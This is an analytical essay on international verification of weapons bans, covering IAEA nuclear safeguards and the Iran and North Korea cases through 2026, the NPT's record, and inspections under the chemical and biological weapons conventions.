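A plant that starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships 60 kg should end with 90 kg. If the operator finds only 89.5 kg, half a kilogram is unaccounted for. Someone may have taken it, or it may be stuck in the pipes, or an instrument may be slightly wrong.

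Measuring everything again at each visit would be slow, so inspectors seal containers they have already checked and install cameras in storage rooms. If the seal is intact and the footage shows nothing unusual, they can still rely on the earlier measurement. The agency calls this continuity of knowledge. In 2025 its staff carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, ran nearly 1,400 cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

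The importance of missing material depends on how much it takes to make a bomb. The IAEA's unit is the significant quantity, which is roughly the amount at which the agency cannot rule out that a country could make one bomb, allowing for material lost in production. It is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, in which at least 20 percent of the atoms are that fissile isotope. The plutonium figure may be too high, since the Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg.

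The IAEA also sets goals for how soon inspectors should notice a loss of nuclear material. According to its glossary, quoted in the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, these goals should roughly match the time a country needs to turn the material into bomb components. The estimate assumes that the country has already built the necessary plants, practised with substitute materials and tested the non-nuclear parts.

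| Material | Time to make bomb components | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same in other pure forms, such as oxide | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium still inside spent reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

For the most dangerous materials, the target time for detecting a diversion is longer than the time needed to turn them into bomb components. A well-prepared country that took plutonium metal the day after an inspection could have finished components before the next one. Safeguards give useful warning about spent fuel and low-enriched uranium, but much less about material that is almost ready for a bomb.

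### The limit of accounting

Accounting works well at ordinary reactors, where inspectors can count the solid fuel assemblies, but badly at plants that dissolve spent fuel in acid to extract the plutonium. Japan designed its plant at Rokkasho to separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. A 1 percent error in a year's measurements would make the plutonium account uncertain by 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

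If the 80 kg is treated as a standard deviation, the agency can keep the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent only by waiting until at least 132 kg seems to be missing before it raises an alarm. A thief would have to take about 264 kg, enough for 33 bombs by the agency's measure, for the chance of an alarm to reach 95 percent. Taking 8 kg would raise that chance from 5 percent to about 6.

Weekly accounting helps detect sudden thefts. The plant handles about 160 kg between measurements, so the error falls to 1.6 kg and a loss of 8 kg stands out. But someone who takes 160 grams a week also has 8 kg after 50 weeks, and no single week looks odd. Adding up the weekly accounts only partly solves this. Random errors largely cancel out, leaving an uncertainty of about 11 kg over the year, but if one badly calibrated instrument reads 1 percent too high every week, the errors add up to 80 kg again.

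In 2003 Japan announced that its smaller plant at Tokai had produced 206 kg less plutonium in 25 years than calculations had predicted. Officials later attributed most of the gap to plutonium lost in waste and to earlier overestimates, and there is no sign that anyone stole any. At such plants the IAEA therefore relies heavily on permanent inspectors, cameras and instruments that show whether the plant is running as its operator claims.

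### Iraq and the sites nobody had declared

Iraq showed that a country could keep nuclear work out of the accounts altogether. It had joined the NPT in 1969, and inspectors visited its declared site at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year and accounted for the reactor fuel. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council gave inspectors the right to search anywhere in the country. They found a large secret programme to enrich uranium, partly with calutrons, machines with huge electromagnets that the Americans had used in the Second World War. In June 1991 inspectors photographed trucks carrying calutron parts away from a military base while Iraqi soldiers fired over the inspectors' heads. Some of the secret work had gone on at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that the earlier inspectors had no right to enter.

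Iraq had also planned to exploit the gap between inspections. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it began a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from fuel that the IAEA had already counted, but the Gulf War interrupted the work.

The IAEA could check what a government had declared, but had little means of finding what the government had left out. In 1997 its Board approved the Additional Protocol, an optional addition to a country's existing inspection agreement. Governments that accept it also report on uranium mines, nuclear research, factories that make centrifuge parts, and all buildings at their nuclear sites. Inspectors can visit many of these places at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already on the site. They can also wipe surfaces with cloth and analyse the dust, because enriching uranium leaves particles that are very hard to remove completely.

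The protocol is voluntary, and Argentina, Brazil and Egypt are among the countries that have refused it. A few years ago the IAEA counted 136 countries with a protocol in force, more than two-thirds of those that have safeguards agreements. Coverage is also thinner in the countries that have nuclear weapons. In India, Israel and Pakistan, inspectors check only particular items, and in the five nuclear-weapon states they check only facilities that the governments have offered, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. Even with a protocol, inspectors can't search wherever they like. They need a question to pursue, and often a tip from a government's spies about where to look.

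### From the inspectors to the Security Council

When inspectors find a problem they can't resolve, the IAEA's director general reports it to the Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states. If the Board finds that a country has broken its safeguards agreement, the agency's statute requires it to report the breach to the Security Council. ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026) points out that the Board still has a lot of discretion over what counts as a reportable breach and how long to wait. The Security Council can then impose sanctions with nine votes out of fifteen, but any of the five permanent members, the same five countries that the NPT allows to have nuclear weapons, can veto them.

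North Korea was the first serious test. In 1992 it declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once. Dust samples suggested that it had done so several times, and American satellite pictures showed what looked like hidden waste stores. When the Board demanded access in February 1993, North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT. The Board found the country in breach and reported it to the Security Council, which asked it to reconsider but imposed no penalty. North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect. Under a 1994 deal with the United States, it froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors.

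The deal collapsed in 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors and in January 2003 announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. The Board again reported North Korea to the Security Council, which imposed no sanctions until October 2006, after North Korea's first nuclear test. Five more tests followed. In November 2026 Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, told the Board that North Korea was expanding its enrichment plant at Yongbyon, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Tổng giám đốc IAEA nói gì về hoạt động làm giàu urani*.

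Iran's case moved faster at first. An exile group revealed an undeclared enrichment plant in 2002. The Board found Iran in breach in September 2005 and reported it to the Security Council the following February. The Council told Iran to stop enriching in July 2006 and imposed sanctions that December, according to *IAEA Referral to UNSC Revives a Two-Decade Dispute as War Complicates Diplomacy*, by the Iranian-American advocacy group NIAC. The Council imposed three more rounds by 2010. NIAC adds that American sanctions, which also threatened foreign companies, did much wider damage to Iran's economy than the UN measures.

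In 2015 Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent and to allow far more inspection, and in return the Security Council lifted its sanctions. Any party to the deal could report a serious breach, and the sanctions would then return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so no permanent member could use its veto to block their return. Donald Trump took the United States out of the deal in 2018. Iran began breaking the limits the next year and by 2021 was enriching to 60 percent. In September 2025 Britain, France and Germany used the procedure to restore the sanctions, although Iran, Russia and China reject the legal basis for doing so.

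| | North Korea | Iran, first case | Iran, second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board finds a breach | April 1993 | September 2005 | June 2025 |
| Report to the Security Council | April 1993, again February 2003 | February 2006 | September 2026 |
| New UN sanctions | October 2006, after a nuclear test | December 2006 | None from this report by late November 2026 |

Inspectors detected the problem in both countries before either had tested a bomb. Other governments had years to respond but did not agree on what to do.

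### Iran after the attacks

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach again, this time for failing to explain traces of uranium at places it had never declared. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States soon joined in. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that inspectors had visited Iranian sites almost daily before the attacks. After the attacks, Iran suspended cooperation. The IAEA (2025) reported that by November inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites but not to the bombed ones.

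The United States and Israel began a second war with Iran on 28 February 2026. The heaviest fighting eased in April, but talks about Iran's nuclear work have made no progress. In November Trump suggested that he did not need a deal.

The main worry is the enriched uranium. Before the first attacks, Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60 percent, enough for ten weapons if enriched further, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. At 60 percent, the stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, and dividing that by the significant quantity of 25 kg gives between ten and eleven weapons. Most of the effort in enrichment goes into the early stages, so by 60 percent a country has done more than nine-tenths of the work needed to reach the 90 percent that weapon designers prefer. The IAEA believes that more than 200 kg of the 60 percent uranium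 is still at one site, but it cannot verify this or say where the rest is. It has also lost track of about 8,600 kg of less enriched uranium.

On 9 September 2026 the IAEA Board voted to report Iran to the Security Council, by 23 votes to three with eight abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against. The Board had put off this step three times, by ABP Live's count. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Council is unlikely to act because Russia and China can veto any resolution and have condemned the Board's decision.

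Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant that month but no other Iranian site, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. In his report of 13 November, Grossi wrote that the IAEA could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use. This means only that the IAEA can no longer rule out that Iran is building a bomb, which Iran denies. Grossi suggested a gradual return of inspectors. At the Board a week later, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to Murphy (2026) in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear*.

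Iran argues that it does not have to allow full inspections while the United States threatens to attack it. Its ambassador in Vienna, Reza Najafi, told the IAEA's Board that it was blaming Iran for a loss of knowledge that the bombing had caused. Mehr News Agency's *Iran rules out IAEA inspection amid continued US threats* quotes his comparison with 1981, when Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor and the IAEA's members passed nearly ten resolutions in response. On 29 November, Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026).

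Grossi replies in Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) that Iran is legally obliged to grant access. He is probably right about the law, since safeguards agreements have no exception for war. But Iran's fear illustrates the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe. If an inspector confirms where the uranium is and the information leaks, Iran's enemies will know where to aim. The United States made this problem worse by offering $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, which Iran said could tempt inspectors to spy. Iran may also be hiding something.

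Some Iranian politicians want Iran to leave the NPT. Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026) reported one withdrawal bill in September, and by November a member of parliament counted nine. TASS's *Iran’s Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal* reported that Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs parliament's national security committee, said on 23 November that parliament could pass a bill quickly once the country's leadership had decided. A foreign ministry spokesman said that the authorities had not decided to leave. Withdrawal would end Iran's safeguards agreement. Iran would also lose its strongest legal argument for enrichment, which rests on Article IV, and might give its enemies a reason to attack again.

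North Korea left the treaty, built bombs and has not been attacked since, while Iran stayed in and two nuclear-armed countries bombed it. The comparison is a little unfair, because North Korea could already destroy much of Seoul with artillery, and Iran had enriched uranium far beyond any civilian need. Still, other governments considering a bomb could reasonably conclude that a country is in the most danger when it is close to having one but has not yet built it.

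### Supports outside the treaty

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. India was not a party to the NPT, so the test did not violate the treaty. The next year seven supplier countries began meeting in London to agree on what they would sell and on what terms. France took part, though it did not join the NPT until 1992. These meetings led to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members. The group has no treaty, decides by consensus and leaves each government to apply its guidelines through national export laws.

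The Nuclear Suppliers Group works because few countries make reactors, enrichment equipment and the specialised parts they need. After the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme, its members agreed to sell reactors and fuel only to countries that put all their nuclear activities under safeguards. The five nuclear-weapon states were exempt from this condition. The members also began to control exports of items with ordinary industrial uses, such as certain machine tools and high-strength steels. These changes made being outside the NPT a greater disadvantage.

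The controls have had large gaps. The Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had brought centrifuge designs home from a job in the Netherlands, later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea through private dealers in several countries. In 2008 the group exempted India from the safeguards condition at the urging of the United States, which wanted closer relations. India has kept its weapons and now has much of the trade that the NPT offers its members.

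Military alliances reduce the demand for nuclear weapons, because a country that believes an ally will defend it has less need for its own bomb. More than thirty countries, including Japan, South Korea and most of Europe, rely on an American promise to defend them, with nuclear weapons if necessary.

The United States can also threaten to withdraw the promise. In the early 1970s South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, started a secret weapons programme after the United States withdrew a division of troops. He arranged to buy a plutonium separation plant from France. American officials told his government that it was risking the loans for its power reactors and its wider relationship with the United States, including on security, and South Korea cancelled the purchase in early 1976. It had ratified the NPT the year before, while the programme was running, so ratification alone had not stopped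 the programme.

Taiwan tried at least twice to develop the means to build a nuclear weapon. The United States forced it to stop work on separating plutonium in the 1970s. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a senior nuclear engineer who had been informing the CIA, left for the United States, and American officials soon made Taiwan shut down the research reactor that could have supplied plutonium for a bomb. Taiwan could hardly refuse, since it depended on the United States for arms and reactor fuel.

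Such threats work only while the ally values the protection and believes it will last. In recent polls, about seven in ten South Koreans said they wanted their country to have its own nuclear weapons.

### How much credit the treaty deserves

In March 1963 President Kennedy told reporters he saw a possibility of 15, 20 or 25 countries having nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine countries have them: the five the NPT recognises, plus India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea. Of the countries that have built a bomb since 1970, only North Korea was a member of the treaty when it started building one.

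Kennedy's forecast is weaker evidence than it looks. He was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, so he had a reason to alarm people. His figures also came more from estimates of which countries could build a bomb than from evidence of which ones wanted to, so many of those countries might never have tried.

Because of the selection problem, the treaty can look very effective in a comparison of members with outsiders even if it influenced no one. Suppose that 80 out of 100 countries have no interest in a bomb and all of them join, while the other 20 are interested and half of them join. If half the interested countries in each group start a weapons programme regardless of the treaty, 5 of the 90 members (about 6 percent) and 5 of the 10 outsiders (50 percent) will do so.

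Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They used the other treaties each government had joined to estimate its general willingness to accept treaty commitments, then compared NPT members with similarly willing non-members. Members were still substantially less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This is probably the best statistical evidence in the treaty's favour. The correction is only partial, because a government's record on trade or human rights treaties would not show whether a dangerous neighbour makes it want a bomb. Also, only around twenty countries have seriously pursued a bomb, so coding a few cases differently could change the result.

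Other researchers give more credit to American pressure. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Nicholas Miller argues that the threat of sanctions deters countries that depend on the United States from starting nuclear programmes. Sanctions are therefore imposed mostly on countries with little to lose, which he says explains why they have usually failed. His evidence is that, after American law made sanctions close to automatic in the late 1970s, new programmes began mainly in countries with few economic and security ties to the United States. Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber found in *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (2014) that countries with a nuclear-armed protector were less likely to seek nuclear weapons. This difference may partly reflect protectors choosing allies that are easy to restrain.

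These explanations are more compatible than they seem. Without inspections, the United States would have known less about whom to threaten, and without a rule that most countries accepted, its threats would have looked like bullying. The treaty also reassured countries that their neighbours were holding back. But South Korea and Taiwan suggest that signing was not enough to restrain a country that felt abandoned. I think a treaty without American pressure behind it would probably have held back many countries with a mild interest in nuclear weapons but few with a strong interest, though this would be hard to prove.

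### Three failed conferences

In May 2026 a four-week NPT review conference in New York ended without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so. These conferences work by consensus, so one member can block agreement. In 2015 the United States objected to a plan for a conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine.

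The main obstacle to consensus at the 2026 review conference was a line in paragraph 15 of the draft, which said that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, cite diplomats who said that the American delegation insisted on the line. Iran rejected it and objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its nuclear sites. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, saw no consensus and did not put the draft to the members.

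The draft had been weakened by then. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five nuclear-weapon states, which agreed on little else, had worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) notes that the draft called only for "constructive dialogue", which is less than Article VI already requires. The draft also no longer mentioned North Korea's weapons or a successor to New START. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concludes that these conferences should not focus on regional disputes, which have now caused three of them to fail. This might produce more documents, but it would have meant leaving out Iran and Ukraine, the two places where armies had attacked or occupied nuclear sites.

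The treaty survives such failures because it doesn't depend on the conferences. Unlike New START, it has had no expiry date since 1995, so members don't need to agree to renew it. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, reminded reporters that all the legal obligations remained. The IAEA also continues its work under separate agreements with each country, and its Board can decide by vote, as it did on Iran in September. Amendments need approval from all five nuclear-weapon states and every member of the Board, among others, so a failed conference can't weaken the text either.

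Nakamitsu also warned the nuclear-weapon states that if they ignored their own promises, they should not assume others would keep theirs. Many countries share her frustration, and in 2017 a large group of them adopted a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons for everyone. No nuclear-armed country has signed it, and all the countries that joined it have stayed in the NPT.

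## Chemical and biological weapons: one ban with inspectors, one without

Unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five countries keep their nuclear weapons, the treaties on chemical and biological weapons apply the same ban to every member. Both build on the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned using these weapons in war but not making them. Around 1970, diplomats began to negotiate the two bans separately because a ban on biological weapons looked easier to agree on. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which governments signed in 1972, has no inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) took another two decades to negotiate and has an inspectorate in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

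Members of the chemical treaty have destroyed every stockpile they declared. The Soviet Union, which helped to write the biological treaty, secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history after signing it. Only the chemical treaty has inspectors, but the two kinds of weapon differ in so many other ways that the comparison is weaker evidence for inspections than it seems.

### Lists, thresholds and factory visits

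The CWC defines a chemical weapon by its purpose. Any toxic chemical counts unless its owner intends it for a use the treaty allows, such as industry or medicine, and holds an amount consistent with that use. Chlorine purifies drinking water, but it becomes a chemical weapon when a helicopter crew drops it on a village. Inspectors can't check everyone's intentions, so the treaty also lists chemicals in three schedules, which determine what factories have to report.

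| Group | Examples | Declare a plant above (per year) | Routine inspection above (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: almost no use except as weapons | Sarin, VX, mustard gas | 100 g | Any declared plant |
| Schedule 2: some commercial use | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | 1 tonne for most | 10 tonnes for most |
| Schedule 3: large commercial use | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
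| Other organic chemicals | Thousands of ordinary products | 200 tonnes, or 30 if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

A country may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals, for purposes such as testing gas masks. Companies send their figures to their government, which passes them to the OPCW each year. Inspectors visit some of the plants, with two days' notice for Schedule 2 and five for the lower-risk groups. They check that the declaration is right and look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals. According to the American Chemical Society, they had visited over 2,000 of more than 5,000 declared industrial sites by June 2014, which left roughly three in five unvisited after seventeen years.

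Companies worried that inspectors would learn their recipes, so the treaty provides for managed access, which lets the host limit what inspectors see as long as it offers another way to settle their doubts. Staff may cover equipment, log off computers and put away papers. They may also ask inspectors to pick a few rooms at random instead of searching them all. The inspectors' instruments can run in a "blinded" mode that compares a sample with a library of banned chemicals and reports only a match, so the rest of the recipe stays secret. The covers on warheads in New START inspections worked on the same principle.

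The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade group, helped negotiators design these rules. Iraq had made poison gas in the 1980s with ingredients and equipment from Western companies, and the industry wanted to repair its reputation. It also preferred one set of rules to a different export ban in each country. In return for its help, the industry got high thresholds for common chemicals and strong protection for trade secrets.

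The treaty also gave chemical manufacturers a commercial reason to want their governments to join. Members may not trade Schedule 1 chemicals with non-members, nor, since 2000, Schedule 2 chemicals. Non-members that buy Schedule 3 chemicals must certify how they will use them. In early 1997, when the United States had still not ratified the treaty, manufacturers warned that they could lose up to $600 million a year in exports. That was the industry lobby's own estimate and probably high, but it gave senators who cared little for arms control an argument for voting yes. The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26, five days before it took effect.

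This penalty for staying out is too small to move a government that thinks its security is at stake. The treaty has 193 members, but Egypt, Israel and North Korea are still outside it, along with South Sudan.

### The inspection nobody has requested

Routine visits cover only declared plants, but the treaty also lets any member request a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory. The accused government cannot refuse, as Wasil and colleagues point out. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council, or 31 members, vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty.

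The host gets at least 12 hours' warning before the team lands. It can then take up to 108 hours to let the team into the site, although inspectors can watch the exits while they wait. Those four and a half days are long enough to move documents or a small laboratory but not to clean up a large nerve gas plant. Once the inspectors are inside, managed access applies.

No member is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. The OPCW held a trial run in the United States in 2001. For years, the United States accused Iran of breaking the treaty but never requested a challenge inspection. A government whose suspicions come from spies may not want to reveal what it knows, and if inspectors find nothing, the accused government can claim innocence. The accused government can also request an inspection of its accuser.

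*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested such an inspection in April 2018 instead of bombing Syrian sites after a gas attack on the town of Douma. An inspection would have been easier to defend legally than the bombing. But Syria had spent years misleading inspectors who were already in the country, and a few days' warning would have helped it do so again. The right to request an inspection may deter some governments even though nobody uses it, because a government that cheats has to plan for a visit. But the longer the right goes unused, the more hostile the first request will probably look.

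### Destroying the declared stockpiles

Eight members declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents. Russia had about 40,000 tonnes, the United States about 28,000, and Albania, India, Iraq, Libya, South Korea and Syria had the rest. OPCW inspectors watched the destruction, which the treaty required by 2007, or by 2012 with an extension. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States on 7 July 2023, when workers in Kentucky destroyed the last rocket filled with sarin. Even Albania, which had only 16 tonnes, missed its deadline after its incinerator burned out.

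The delays came mostly from cost, technical trouble and, in the United States, residents who did not want incinerators nearby. Other members complained but gave the late countries more time. Chayes and Chayes would consider this the right way to treat a government that is trying to comply but can't do so on time.

Some of this destruction would have happened anyway. Congress had ordered the army to destroy most of the American stockpile in 1985, and in 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to reduce theirs to 5,000 tonnes each. But the two sides probably wouldn't both have destroyed their entire stockpiles without being able to watch each other do it.

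Inspectors could confirm only that governments had destroyed the weapons they declared. In March 2018 someone used a Novichok, a nerve agent of Soviet design, against a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blames Russia, which denies it. Less than six months earlier, the OPCW had certified that Russia's declared stockpile was destroyed. If Britain is right, Russia had secretly kept or rebuilt a small capability while it was destroying that stockpile. Members added Novichoks to Schedule 1 in 2019.

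### Syria: a false declaration

On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with sarin killed more than a thousand people in Ghouta, on the edge of Damascus. Syria had refused to join the CWC for twenty years, but it joined within weeks of the attack, under pressure from Russia and the United States, to avoid American air strikes (Arab News, *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*). Uzumcu (2024), who led the OPCW at the time, writes that he and the UN each wanted to run the disarmament mission and agreed to run it jointly. More than thirty countries and the European Union helped fund it. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and ships had carried them out of the country by the end of June 2014, during a civil war, in an operation unlike any an inspectorate had carried out before.

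The declaration was incomplete. In its *OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026)*

Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) have raised 26 problems with Syria's chemical weapons declaration since 2014 and had settled only seven by May 2026. Syria had declared 26 sites, but the OPCW has information about more than 100 others that may have been involved in the country's chemical weapons programme.

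Gas attacks continued too. At first the OPCW could establish whether someone had used a chemical weapon, but could not identify the attacker. From 2015 a joint team with the UN could name those responsible, and it blamed the Syrian government for several attacks. Russia, Syria's ally, then vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate in the Security Council. No member has a veto in the OPCW, so in June 2018 its members voted by 82 to 24 to let the organisation itself identify attackers in Syria. In April 2020 its investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin and chlorine on the town of Ltamenah three years earlier. Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* notes that the OPCW's staff had never before formally accused a member of using chemical weapons.

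The Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare what chemical weapons it still had, and Syria did nothing. In April 2021 the members voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend its right to vote and to sit on the council, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. They had never done this to a member before. The penalty did little harm to President Bashar al-Assad, who was already under heavy sanctions and had Russia to protect him from worse.

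Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government let the inspectors in. The OPCW reported that by May 2026 they had visited more than 20 suspected sites and found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. But 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo, and the Syrian army opened an investigation.

In July 2026 the Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus, citing a "significant change in circumstances" (Taha, 2026, *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*). The suspension was supposed to last until Syria had completed every step the council had demanded in 2020, and in May it had completed none. But in November 2025 members had adopted *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (OPCW, 2025), which let the council take partial progress into account. This was a reasonable way to treat a government that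 had inherited the weapons and was helping to find them.

In August inspectors confirmed that 42 of the newly discovered bombs had been destroyed, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). Syria now wants a timetable for ending the special measures against it. The inspectors had known for a decade that Assad's declaration was false, but they learned what was missing from it only after the revolution.

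### Ukraine and a powerful member

The CWC allows police to use tear gas but forbids soldiers to use it as a method of warfare. Ukraine accuses Russian troops of dropping it into trenches to drive soldiers into the open, where they can be shot. Ukraine counts 14,000 such incidents, including 3,000 in which soldiers needed medical care (Quell, 2026, *Investigation concludes Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops*).

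In November 2024 the OPCW confirmed that samples from a Ukrainian trench contained the tear gas CS. The organisation stressed that it was not trying to identify the source (Ukrainska Pravda, 2024). Two more reports followed in 2025. Russia questioned whether the samples had been kept secure on their way to the laboratory, according to Arms Control Today's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine*. Russia denies using chemical weapons and accuses Ukraine of doing so.

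The OPCW's investigators can look for attackers on their own authority only in Syria. Elsewhere, the 2018 decision lets the organisation help a member that is investigating an attack on its own territory. Ukraine asked for this help, and in November 2026 it published a report on a grenade attack in September 2024. Its investigators had found a video on a pro-Russian Telegram channel that they say shows a drone dropping the grenade, and they concluded that the drone was Russian. A week later, 34 countries and the European Union called on the OPCW to identify the perpetrators, according to Reuters' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use*.

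Even a clear finding would leave the members with few options. They could suspend Russia's rights by a two-thirds vote, as they did with Syria, or refer the case to the Security Council, where Russia has a veto. So far they have voted Russia off the Executive Council. According to TASS's *Russia remains without seat in OPCW Executive Council after losing vote* (2026), Russia lost its seat by a single vote in 2023 and failed to regain it in November 2026, when it won 46 votes and Estonia took one of the two seats with 111. By Ukraine's count, the attacks have continued despite these votes.

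### A ban on trust

The Biological Weapons Convention forbids members to develop, make or store germs and toxins in kinds or amounts that have no peaceful justification. President Nixon had already given up American biological weapons in 1969. Germs act slowly and spread unpredictably, and the United States had nuclear weapons to deter attacks. Many governments therefore thought they were giving up weapons they did not much want, and they accepted the treaty without inspections.

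A small support office in Geneva serves the Biological Weapons Convention. Members are supposed to send yearly reports on their laboratories and on unusual outbreaks, but many don't, and nobody checks the reports. A member that suspects another can complain to the Security Council. In 1972, as now, several of the countries most able to run a large secret programme had a veto there.

The Soviet government set up Biopreparat in 1973, officially as a civilian organisation that made vaccines and medicines. At its height it employed about 30,000 people at dozens of sites, and alongside the army's laboratories it prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. Ken Alibek, who ran its plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, later said the plant could have made hundreds of tonnes of anthrax a year in wartime.

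The first public sign came in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from an army laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people downwind. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. The US government didn't believe them, but some American scientists found the story plausible, and no one had the right to inspect the site. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the programme. Britain and the United States confronted Gorbachev in private. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed, and Alibek defected to the United States the same year.

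### The protocol of 2001

In 1995 members of the BWC began to negotiate a protocol that would have added inspectors. The draft would have required governments to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, and it provided for routine visits and investigations of suspected violations. In July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other negotiators that the United States could not support the draft and that further changes would not save it. In December the United States tried to end the negotiators' mandate.

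The American government argued that the visits would not catch a cheat, who could hide a weapons programme in an undeclared building or an ordinary vaccine plant. It also feared that inspectors would learn the secrets of drug companies (a worry Wasil and colleagues mention) and of its own defences against germ attacks. It thought the protocol might weaken its export controls as well.

In biology, the same inspections can be both too weak and too intrusive. A routine visit would reveal a great deal about a country with hundreds of open laboratories, but only what a cheating country chose to declare. This created a transparency-security trade-off, because convincing a rival required more openness than the United States would accept. European governments replied that imperfect visits would still make cheating riskier and more expensive. American negotiators had also pressed for some of the limits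 that made the visits weak.

In September 2001 *The New York Times* reported that the United States had secretly built a small germ plant in Nevada from commercial parts and had worked on a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet. The government said both projects were for defence, which the treaty allows. An inspector who found the same things in another country might have concluded that they were part of a weapons programme.

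A working group has been discussing ways to strengthen the treaty, including verification, since 2023. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that the group made some progress at its August session on a body to review new science, but members still disagreed about controls on transfers of materials and technology. The group then had five days of negotiation left to finish its recommendations for a 2027 review conference.

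### Would inspectors have found Biopreparat?

The closest thing to a test came in January 1991, when British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites. Thanks to Pasechnik, they knew what to look for. They saw chambers for testing explosions and far more production capacity than vaccines required, and they left convinced that the programme was offensive. Their hosts had cleaned up beforehand and admitted nothing. Inspectors on a routine visit, without a defector's help, might well have accepted the claim that the sites were for vaccine work. Russia later allowed a few more visits but never opened its military laboratories.

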